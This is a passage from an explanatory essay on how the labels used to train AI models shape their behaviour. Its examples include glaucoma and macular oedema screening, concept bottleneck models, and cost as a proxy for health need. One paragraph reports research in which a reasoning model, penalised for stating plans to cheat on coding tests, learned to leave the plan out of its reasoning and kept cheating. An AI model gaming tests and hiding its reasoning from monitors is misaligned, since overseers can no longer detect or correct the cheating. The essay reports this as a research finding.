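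The most direct evidence on copying experts comes from a Lisbon study, *Artificial intelligence based glaucoma screening in primary care* (Lima-Cabrita, Wehbi and colleagues, 2026), in which both software and experts assessed 671 people aged 55 to 65. The software referred 10% of them and the experts 18%. The software found 78% of glaucoma cases and the doctors 75%, according to The Independent's *AI could revolutionise glaucoma detection. Here’s 6 things everyone should know* (2026). The published rates imply roughly 45 cases, so the gap in detection amounts to one or two people, and the difference in referrals is more solid. A model that closely copied these experts would have sent nearly twice as many people to hospital as the software did and found about as much glaucoma.

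Luís Abegão Pinto, one of the Lisbon researchers, argues in Ophthalmology Times' *IGS 2026 population based normative data could transform AI in glaucoma* (2026) that AI tools need data from whole populations instead of data shaped by referral. But expert opinion remains a common standard. *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis* describes a system built to replicate a specialist's reading of three signs and tested against the consensus of three specialists. Its sensitivity of 90.3% measures how well it matches that consensus.

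Developers can train on patients' later outcomes instead of expert opinion, but they can lose most of their data while they wait. In *Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs*, Hitzl, Lenzhofer and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict who would stay free of glaucoma, or at least need no treatment, over about ten years. They had complete data for only 585 of the 6,889 people examined at the start, after an average follow-up of 11 years.

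### Ability and inclination

Phene and colleagues also asked ten people who had played no part in setting the reference standard to grade 411 of the test photographs. Their sensitivity ranged from 29.2% to 73.6%, and the three glaucoma specialists among them scored 37.5%, 52.8% and 63.9%. The network's sensitivity was 76.1%, significantly higher than that of seven of the ten, at similar or better specificity. So the network agreed with the panels more often than most individuals did, which is useful but doesn't show that it was better at finding glaucoma. It also had an advantage because its threshold was tuned on specialists' majority votes.

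A grader can miss cases through failing to see what is there or through wanting more evidence before referring anyone. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first developed for problems such as reading radar, measures the two separately. If H is the share of cases needing referral that a person refers, FA is the share of other cases that the person refers, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

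discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

A high d′ means the person is good at telling the cases apart, and a high c means the person is reluctant to refer.

One of the ten graders, an ophthalmologist, had a sensitivity of 73.6% and a specificity of 75.8%. One of the specialists scored 52.8% and 88.2%. Both have a d′ of about 1.3, so they were roughly equally good at telling the eyes apart, but the specialist needed more evidence to refer. Graders also differed in ability. One optometrist had a sensitivity of 70.8% and another 29.2%, with nearly the same specificity, which gives d′ values of 1.7 and 0.9.

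A doctor's inclination to refer seems fairly stable. Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney (2020), in *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, gave 252 English general practitioners (GPs) 48 short descriptions of patients who might have bowel cancer and asked which they would refer urgently. A referral counted as correct if the patient's estimated risk was above 3%, the national threshold. The GPs referred 74% of the patients above the threshold and 46% of those below it. A year earlier, 165 of them had taken part in a similar study on lung cancer. Their ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones was uncorrelated between the two studies (r = 0.01), but their reluctance to refer was moderately correlated (r = 0.39). Because the correlation was only moderate, a doctor's inclination also varies with the disease and the occasion. As a group, the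 GPs were much more willing to refer for bowel cancer than for lung cancer.

In *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of this stable trait. They gave 200 GPs nine patient descriptions each, showed them an algorithm's estimate of the patient's risk, let them revise their answers and then asked about their values. At the same judged risk, GPs referred more if they saw more benefit to patients in referral, or if they thought a missed cancer was much worse than an unnecessary referral. GPs kept their referral answer three times in four after seeing the estimate, and seeing it did not significantly weaken the influence of their values.

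The GPs also said how many referrals of people without cancer they would accept to find one cancer. The average was 43, a threshold of 1/44, or 2.3%. But 17% would accept 90 or more, a threshold of about 1.1% or lower. These answers did not predict how the GPs had dealt with the nine patients, so few of them can have been applying a numerical threshold. The patients were also hypothetical, so the GPs had no waiting list or hospital complaints to consider.

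### What a stable inclination does to labels

Suppose that five referrers all judge risk correctly but refer at different thresholds: 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%. If cases reach them at random, a model trained on their decisions learns the share of referrers who would refer a case like this one. A person with a risk of 5% gets a score of 0.4, one with a risk of 8% gets 0.6 and one with a risk of 12% gets 0.8. In general, the score for a person with risk r is

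P(label = 1 | r) = share of referrers whose threshold is below r.

The score never falls as the risk rises, so it preserves the ranking by risk, apart from ties, but its value is not the risk itself. A programme that refers everyone who scores above 0.5 is using the middle referrer's risk threshold, 6% in this case, probably without the people who run it realising.

Differential label error can arise when cases do not reach referrers at random. Suppose the referrer with the 2% threshold works at one clinic and the one with the 20% threshold at another, and the clinics use different cameras. If the network can detect from a photograph which camera took it, a person with a 10% risk would score close to 1 at the first clinic and close to 0 at the second. Developers who commission labels can prevent this by sending each clinic's photographs to graders at random, but those who use old records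 cannot.

Graders who grade more images have more influence on the network. In Google's training set, half of the graders gave fewer than about 860 grades each, but the average was over 2,000, so a minority supplied most of the labels. Which discs the network classed as referable therefore depended heavily on how cautious those graders were.

It is also hard to choose good referrers to copy. A developer who selected practices by a natural measure, the share of their urgent referrals that turn out to be cancer, would mainly be selecting for reluctance to refer. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2020) found that GPs in practices with a high share were more reluctant to refer, but no better at distinguishing patients who needed referral from those who didn't.

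Panels help with some of this. If a share q of all graders would refer a case, and each case goes to three graders at random, the chance that the majority refers it is

3q² − 2q³.

Adjudication makes labels more consistent, including labels that reflect a mistake most graders share. When 80% of graders would refer a case, the panel's majority refers it 90% of the time, which removes about half of the chance disagreement. But when 90% of graders share the same mistake, the panel makes it 97% of the time.

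### When experts are also the reference standard

If the same kind of expert labels both the training data and the test data, testing can't detect mistakes common to both sets of labels. Research on age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision in older people, relies almost entirely on such tests. Luo and Wang (2026), in *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, pooled 14 studies of systems that detect the referable form of the disease in photographs and found a combined sensitivity of 0.91 and specificity of 0.93.

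In all 14 studies the reference standard was human grading. Most of the graders used severity scales from the Age-Related Eye Disease Study (AREDS), a large American study, and the researchers then counted certain grades as referable. This is a firmer basis than intuition, because people with those grades are known to be at much higher risk of losing sight. But the studies used different thresholds for referral, and eight of them used photographs from AREDS itself, so the 14 studies are not fully independent of one another. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, and specificity from 0.66 to 1.00. Most studies also left out photographs too poor to grade, which a real screening programme can't do.

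The pooled figures therefore show that software can reproduce expert grades of good photographs, but they don't count the people with the disease whom both the software and the experts missed. Luo and Wang note that photographs may not reveal all the leakage an OCT scan would show, and leakage is a sign of the form of the disease that needs prompt treatment. A system could score 100% against the expert grades and still miss such patients. In their comparison with human graders, the software had 2% lower sensitivity and 2% higher specificity, but this result has the same limitation because other human graders decided who was right.

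### Past admissions and hiring decisions

Eye doctors can compare their referrals with a scan, but schools and employers never find out how the people they rejected would have done. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) cites two well-known failures. St George's Medical School in London used an algorithm trained on its own past admissions decisions, and the algorithm had learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Amazon's experimental recruiting algorithm marked down applications from women's colleges.

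Both algorithms could have done this while working correctly. Suppose selectors had admitted 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified female applicants. A model that gave men a score of 0.3 and women a score of 0.2 would predict those decisions better than one that gave everybody 0.25. A developer who judged the two models by their fit to past decisions would choose the one that discriminates, and more data would only make the choice clearer. Removing the applicant's sex from the data would not be enough if other information, such as the name of a college, revealed it.

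Coston proposes testing whether such a model's scores predict an acceptable outcome, such as a student's later marks, clearly better than they predict something the model should not predict, such as race or gender. If they do not, the developer has no grounds for claiming that the model measures merit. An admissions model that Coston tested passed for gender but not for race. Failing does not prove that the model was predicting race, since a model can also fail because there is too little data.

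## Training on intermediate markers

A referral opinion combines what an expert sees in a photograph with what the expert thinks should happen next. A two-step system separates these. The first step predicts intermediate markers, such as whether there is a bleed in the retina, how thick the retina is, or how swollen and twisted the vessels are in a premature infant's eye. The second step turns the markers into a decision, using either a written rule or a second model trained on past cases. Graders in England already do this by hand, grading the lesions and then applying a fixed rule for referral.

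When a programme trains on markers, a second expert can check the labels. The programme can also change its referral rule, say from one bleed to three, without retraining, as long as the first step counts the bleeds. And when the system refers a healthy person, staff can find out whether the first step detected a bleed that wasn't there or the rule set the threshold too low.

The design can also be used beyond images. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that some recent software, called "typed decision models", has the same structure. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about a case, and a rule written by the developer turns the answers into an action. For example, a benefits agency could ask whether a form states an income and whether the payslip matches it, and send the claim for review if either answer is no.

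### What the markers leave out

The second step receives only the markers, so anything else in the image is lost. Suppose the system's only marker for swelling is fatty deposits in the retina, and 1,000 people have none. For 900 of them, the risk of swelling is 2%. The other 100 have a faint change in the photograph that isn't on the list of markers, and their risk is 30%. The average risk is 4.8%, so with a referral threshold of 10% the system refers none of the 1,000 and misses 48 cases of swelling. A model trained directly on swelling could learn to refer the 100 people with the faint change, which would catch 30 of the 48 cases.

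The second step uses only the markers, m, so it can at best estimate P(Y = 1 | m), while a direct model that uses the whole image, x, can in principle estimate P(Y = 1 | x). The two are equal if, among people with the same markers, the rest of the image carries no information about the outcome. A set of markers with this property is called complete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that marker sets are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which markers a task will need.

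Small errors in the first step can also add up. If a rule refers anyone with at least one of 12 signs, and each sign's detector independently gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy eyes, the system refers 1 − 0.99¹², or 11%, of healthy people. At 2% per detector, it refers 22%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had software check images of Sudoku boards against 27 conditions. Lowering the resolution made each detector only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong marker rose from a quarter to more than half.

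### Diabetic macular oedema

Diabetic macular oedema is a swelling of the macula that causes many people with diabetes to lose vision. Doctors confirm it with an OCT scan, but scanners are too expensive and awkward for most screening sites. Programmes have instead looked in ordinary photographs for hard exudates (fatty deposits left by leaking vessels) close to the centre of the macula.

Exudates are a poor guide to whether an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan will show macular oedema. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2018) cites one study in which only 42% of patients with exudates had macular oedema on OCT. In another, a third of the eyes with oedema on OCT had no exudates or similar signs in the fundus photograph.

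The Google-led team kept photographs as the input but changed the labels, basing them on OCT scans. They collected 6,039 photographs of untreated eyes from a hospital in Bangkok, along with an OCT scan of each eye. Two doctors used the scans to measure the thickness of the retina at the centre of the macula, and an eye counted as positive if the retina there was at least 250 micrometres thick. The network learned to predict this label from the photograph alone.

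Varadarajan and colleagues then tested the network on 1,033 more photographs from Bangkok, which three American retina specialists also graded. A second test used 990 photographs of American patients with at least moderate retinopathy and compared the network with trained graders. In both tests, the researchers set the network's threshold to roughly match the human graders' sensitivity.

| | Bangkok: network | Bangkok: three specialists | US: network | US: graders |
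|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 82–85% | 57% | 55% |
| Specificity | 80% | 45–50% | 91% | 79% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 36–38% | 35% | 18% |

In the Bangkok test, 272 of every 1,000 eyes had swelling at the centre. The network would wrongly flag about 146 of the other 728, and a typical specialist about 390. The cases the network missed were also milder. Of the swollen eyes it missed, 35% were within 25 micrometres of the cut-off, compared with 17% of those the specialists missed.

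The network and the specialists had the same photographs, so the photographs must have held information that the specialists did not use. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the useful information was near the centre of the macula. A network given only a circle around the centre, with a radius of one disc diameter, had an AUC above 0.85, close to the 0.89 for the whole photograph. The researchers did not identify the features the network used, so a grader can't confirm the result by looking at the photograph again, but a scan of the eye would show whether the result is correct.

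The American results are weaker. The network missed 43% of the swollen eyes, about as many as the graders did. Only 7.8% of these eyes were swollen, which lowers the predictive value but does not explain the drop in sensitivity. The camera, the scanner, the patients and the definition of swelling had all changed, and the study cannot separate their effects. With only about 77 swollen eyes, the true sensitivity could be from 47% to 69%. Neither test used an ordinary screening population, since one group came from a specialist clinic and the other excluded everyone with mild or no retinopathy.

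The exudate rule made sense for an older treatment. A large American trial showed in 1985 that laser reduced the risk of vision loss in one type of macular oedema, and screening programmes wrote their grading rules while laser was still the standard treatment. Doctors later switched to injections of drugs that block VEGF, a protein that makes vessels leak. Most of the major trials of these drugs used OCT to decide whom to treat, and the injections improved vision by about 10 to 13 letters on an eye chart. Late treatment may bring less improvement. Programmes now needed to find eyes with swelling at the centre, but their graders were still looking for exudates.

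The graders were still as good at finding exudates, but the rule they followed was out of date, so an audit of their work against that rule would have found nothing wrong. People with moderate retinopathy normally return for a check within 3 to 12 months, but those with suspected swelling at the centre need an appointment within one month. Of the people with moderate retinopathy whom the exudate rule would have referred urgently, 77% in the Thai data and 88% in the American data did not have this swelling.

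The new marker also misses eyes that meet the older criteria for laser treatment but are not swollen at the centre. The network was not designed to find these eyes, although a small non-randomised study suggests that laser helps them.

Thickness is itself only a marker. Many eyes with swelling at the centre still see well, and doctors normally consider eyesight as well as the scan before starting injections. Even a network that predicted thickness perfectly would therefore refer eyes that still see well along with those that need treatment now. The cut-off is easy to change, though. When Varadarajan and colleagues raised it to 280 or 300 micrometres without retraining the network, the network's accuracy was similar or better. Cancer screening trials also rely on a marker when they count late-stage cancers instead of deaths.

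### Knee pain

The usual marker for knee osteoarthritis is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957. Radiologists assign it from an X-ray by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss a source of pain inside the knee.

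Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They trained a network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research study, using the pain that patients reported in each knee as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. They then tested it on patients it had not seen. The racial gap in pain was 9% smaller when they compared people with the same radiologist's grade, and 43% smaller when they compared people with the same network score.

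So some of the unexplained pain is correlated with X-ray features that the grade leaves out. This matters because doctors consider the grade when they decide who should have a knee replacement. A network trained to predict the grade would have left out the same features, no matter how accurately it predicted the grade.

Reported pain is also an imperfect target, because it depends on mood and medication as well as on the joint. A network could shrink the unexplained gap by picking up features that are more common in one racial group, whether or not those features cause pain. The study did not use the score to choose treatments, so it doesn't show that doing so would have helped patients.

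### Mapping the tissue before referral

Developers can keep the markers and lose less information by making them more detailed. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, did this for OCT scans at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Their first network segmented each scan, labelling every point as one of 15 types of tissue, disease feature or artefact. A second network received only this map of labels and recommended one of four levels of referral, from urgent to observation only.

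The first network learned from only 877 scans because the tissue in each had to be outlined by hand, which is slow. The second learned from nearly 15,000 scans with a known diagnosis and referral. On 997 test patients, the system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5%, an error rate similar to that of the two best of eight specialists.

The separation made it easier to adapt the system to a different make of scanner. At first, the system got 46.6% of referrals wrong on the new machine's scans. The team retrained only the first network, using 152 scans from that machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4% in a test on 116 patients. The second network needed no retraining because a map of the retina means the same thing whichever machine took the scan.

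### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned the two-step design into a general method, in which the markers are called concepts. One layer of a neural network has one unit for each concept, and the network makes its final prediction using only this layer's output. Users can read the predicted concepts, correct any that are wrong and see how the final prediction changes.

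The two steps can learn separately, each from the true labels. Alternatively, the second step can learn from the first step's predictions, which lets it adjust to the first step's mistakes. Or both can learn together by minimising

error on the final target + λ × error on the concepts,

where a larger λ keeps the concepts closer to their intended meaning. Koh and colleagues tried all of these on two tasks. One was to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from knee X-rays and ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to tell 200 species of birds apart from 112 concepts such as wing colour.

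| Training method | Knees: root mean square error | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Steps trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Second step trained on the first step's predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Steps trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as an additional training task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

For knees, using the concepts did not reduce accuracy, and one bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard model. But radiologists use these features to determine the grade, so the concepts already covered nearly everything the model needed. Predicting pain from the same ten concepts would have been a harder test.

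Replacing just two of the predicted knee concepts with the radiologists' values also reduced the error, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections from the dataset, and no radiologist worked with the system. With a very small λ, though, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse.

### Leakage

That odd result can arise from leakage, which is when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose a score above 0.5 means that a knee has a bone spur. If both steps learn together, the score might settle at 0.7 for knees with only a spur and at 0.9 for knees that also have fluid in the joint, although fluid isn't on the list of concepts. A radiologist would read both scores as "spur present", but the second step can use the difference. If the radiologist then confirms the spur by setting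 the score to 1, the system loses the information about the fluid.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaked information about the final target from leaked information about other concepts. The first kind is present when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I (mutual information) measures how much one quantity reveals about another, C is the true concept, Ĉ is its predicted score and Y is the final target. By the paper's definition, there is no leakage if the first step learns without reference to the final target and passes on only yes or no.

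Skirzyński and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model that sorted cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. They wrote the sorting rule themselves, so they knew the right answer for every part. In one version, an image-and-text model called CLIP labelled the concepts for training. The resulting bottleneck model was right 71.9% of the time, but only 53.6% of the time when they replaced every concept with its true value. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they instead rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no, which left its answers unchanged. The second step, which sorts the robots using those scores, had therefore relied on their exact values. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

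Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is justified because a model with an incomplete list of concepts can't be accurate without it. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. Correcting the concepts still helped the second model, because its training had also penalised errors made when all the concepts were set to their true values. The two models also mostly agreed on which five inputs counted most towards each species.

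This is a good argument for leakage when the aim is an accurate model that can accept occasional corrections. It is less convincing for a programme that chose two steps to control its referral rule, because each decision would then depend partly on information the rule doesn't mention. The leaked information could also be a shortcut, such as which clinic took the picture. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem for neural networks in general.

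### Recent evidence on lost accuracy

The knee and bird results are six years old, and newer studies are mixed. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that bottlenecks often lower accuracy, and that adding unlabelled units narrows the gap but makes the model harder to interpret. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the choice of concepts limits how far any design can avoid this trade-off.

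*Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) compared models with and without a concept bottleneck at classifying 764 lung nodules on CT scans as malignant or benign. The concepts were six features that radiologists had rated, such as how spiky the nodule's edge was. For a convolutional network, adding the bottleneck lowered the AUC from 0.908, the highest of any model, to 0.845. For Mamba, a newer type of network, it lowered the AUC from 0.869 to 0.843. It made almost no difference for a vision transformer (0.876 without the bottleneck and 0.873 with it). The malignancy labels were also radiologists' ratings, not biopsy results, which should have favoured models built on the features that radiologists look at.

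In the robot task, the bottleneck model's accuracy depended heavily on its list of concepts. A standard network was right 88% of the time. With every relevant concept on the list, the bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time, or 92.0% after every concept was corrected. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced one concept, whether the feet were pointy or flat, with the six foot shapes in the training data. Four other shapes appeared only in the test data. With every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck model was now right 85.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 92% on robots with familiar feet but 77% on those with new ones, because none of its concepts could describe the new shapes. Three other designs, which passed additional image information to the second step, also failed to beat the standard network.

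Real reviewers make mistakes, so it may be better not to have them check everything. With the full list of concepts, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by checking at most one uncertain concept per robot. Letting the same expert check all the uncertain concepts gave only 86.0%.

Concepts helped far more in the Sudoku task. The software had to reach 99% accuracy on the boards it classified and could leave the rest to a person. At the higher resolution, the standard network could classify only 2.6% of boards, compared with 79.8% for the basic bottleneck model without any human checks. A board is valid only if all 27 conditions hold, and the conditions are probably easier to learn one by one than all at once. Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar gains in checking documents, where a valid form must also meet many conditions. That makes the design more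 promising for benefit claims than for diseases whose signs nobody can fully list.

Another way to reduce the loss is to let software find the concepts. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a standard network and repeatedly adds the concept that best explains what the bottleneck model still gets wrong. On six image datasets, the resulting model matched the standard network or came within two percentage points of it. The skin lesion dataset needed the most concepts, taking 135 to reach 90% of the bottleneck model's full accuracy. Because nobody labels the concepts in advance, people have to work out what each one means and have no expert labels to check them against. Stammer and colleagues also warn that if the standard network relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck model will reproduce it.

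### Markers used only in training

A developer can also use markers to help a network learn without requiring it to base its decisions on them. The glaucoma system described earlier did this by learning optic disc features alongside the referral assessment. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes another such system, trained on mammography examinations from six sites in the German screening programme. Radiologists outlined the suspicious areas that had led to a biopsy. The network trained on labels for small patches, whole images and whole examinations, but Leibig and colleagues judged it only on whether it detected cancer in the examination.

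The outlines are useful because a tumour may fill only a small part of one of the four images in an examination, and a label for the whole examination doesn't show where it is. On data from two new sites, the network working alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for a single radiologist. In a simulation where the network decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's alone and specificity was 1.0 point higher. These comparisons don't show how much the outlines contributed, because they don't include a network trained without outlines.

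Koh and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, and found that adding the concepts as a second training task reduced misclassified birds from 17.3% to 16.2% and the error on knees from 0.443 to 0.425. The gains are small, but the method was the most accurate for birds and came close to the best bottleneck models for knees. An incomplete list of markers also does less harm here, because the network can still use the rest of the image. However, the programme gives up control over the rule, because correcting a predicted marker does not change the final prediction, and changing the definition of a referable case may require retraining the network.

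### Rewarding steps or answers in language models

Developers who train language models to reason must similarly choose whether to reward each step of a solution or only the final answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used both kinds of score to choose among many attempted solutions to maths problems. Scoring by the steps led to a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% when scoring by the answer. Later work on training itself has been less favourable to step rewards. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, relied mainly on rewards for correct answers and reported that step rewards were hard to define and open to exploitation. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat on coding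 tests. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. Rewarding only the answer avoids this problem, but it also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it requires an answer that someone can check.

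## Records that measure service use instead of need

A lesion or a thickness can be measured for anyone who has had the relevant scan. Many other labels come from administrative records, such as diagnosis codes, bills, arrests and benefit decisions. These records exist only where a person has had contact with a service.

An illness appears in a medical record after the ill person seeks help, gets an appointment and is believed, and a clinician enters the right code. Suppose that at each of these four steps, 90% of the ill people who reach it get through in one group, and 80% do in another. The records then contain 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the illness in the first group and 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the illness in the second. A 10-point gap at each step becomes a 25-point gap in the label. This is differential label error, so people in the second group need a higher true risk to get the same score from a model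 trained on these records.

Closer attention can also add entries to a person's record. Someone who sees a doctor every month has more chances to be diagnosed than an equally ill person who goes once in five years. A model trained on labels from these records learns a mixture of who is ill, who can get care and whom the service watches closely.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

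"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its care management programme, and asked the doctors of other patients in the top 45% to consider enrolling them.

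Cost was a reasonable label because insurers record it for everyone they cover, sicker people usually cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The usual check on such a label is whether the score predicts it equally well in each group, and this score nearly did. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

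Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

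The score could predict cost accurately but not health because the hospital's Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Their costs were higher for emergency visits and dialysis, and lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists. Lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes as possible reasons, but their data do not show how much each contributes.

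A simulation removed the health gap from the score to measure its effect on who was selected. It repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. Among patients automatically identified for the programme, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but a real model would probably not achieve all of it, because the swaps relied on patients' conditions in the year the software was trying to predict, which nobody knows in advance.

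### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own, which differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each model on patients it had not seen, and the table shows the results for patients with the top 3% of scores.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
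|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ modestly in what they predict, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost. A programme meant to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost little by switching from total cost to chronic conditions, and would have gained by switching to avoidable cost.

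Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. In a simulation, they would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen. The comparison is rough because the simulation left out administrative rules that also affected enrolment.

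After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include this change in a later version of the product.

These results show that a different label can remove most of the gap, but not that any hospital received a corrected score. Later re-analyses have used the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. Those data imitate the records from 2013 to 2015, so the re-analyses can't show whether the scores hospitals used in 2025 or 2026 still predicted cost.

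### Which paths make a proxy biased

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use causal diagrams to work out what a test on a proxy reveals about the true outcome. Let Y be the true outcome, Z the proxy and A the group a person belongs to. They ask whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group:

E[Y | score, A] = E[Y | score].

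This property is called sufficiency. The cost score roughly had it for cost but not for health.

Some proxies are effects of the true outcome. For example, illness leads to medical bills. Such a proxy is biased if group membership affects it other than through the true outcome, so that equally ill people in different groups have different bills on average. In the cost data, group membership also affected bills through access to care.

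Other proxies cause the true outcome, as when retinal damage leads to loss of sight. Such a proxy is unbiased if people with the same damage are equally likely to lose their sight, whatever their group. If one group usually gets treatment later, its members will lose their sight more often at the same level of damage, so the proxy is biased even if every retinal photograph is graded correctly.

What a developer can conclude from a test depends on the kind of proxy.

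| Kind of proxy | The score passes the test on the proxy | The score fails the test on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased effect of the true outcome | It may still fail on the true outcome, because noise in the proxy can hide a gap | It also fails on the true outcome |
| Unbiased cause of the true outcome | It also passes on the true outcome | It may still pass on the true outcome |
| Biased proxy | It probably fails on the true outcome | This doesn't settle whether it passes on the true outcome |

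The last row is the most useful in practice, because a developer would normally treat a pass as a good sign. But a model that fits a biased proxy well in every group has usually learned the bias too. Mhasawade and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where models trained on a biased proxy passed when tested against that proxy but failed when tested against the true outcome.

Mhasawade and colleagues then trained a model to predict cost on the synthetic hospital data, treating the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health. Without race as an input, White patients cost slightly more than Black patients with the same score. A developer who looked only at cost might try to fix this by adding race to the model. When the researchers did so, the difference in cost at the enrolment threshold they examined disappeared, but the difference in chronic conditions grew because the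 model had become better at predicting that Black patients would receive less care.

The method is hard to apply because it requires someone who knows the setting well enough to draw the right diagram, and at least one unbiased proxy to compare with the suspect one. The diagrams are also valid only if the model's inputs affect the later quantity solely through the earlier one. This is doubtful for cost, since a patient's type of insurance can change the bill without changing the illness.

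The number of chronic conditions may also be biased, because a condition counts only after a diagnosis. If doctors had missed 10% of Black patients' conditions and 5% of White patients', the recorded averages of 4.8 and 3.8 would correspond to true averages of about 5.3 and 4.0, a gap of 1.3 conditions instead of 1.0. If poor access to care also leads to missed diagnoses, the published comparison probably understates the gap.

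### Sepsis alerts and clinicians' suspicion

Records can also reflect what clinicians already suspect. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Many hospitals therefore use software that scores every patient several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high.

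Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and cases they never recognised counted as negatives. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment.

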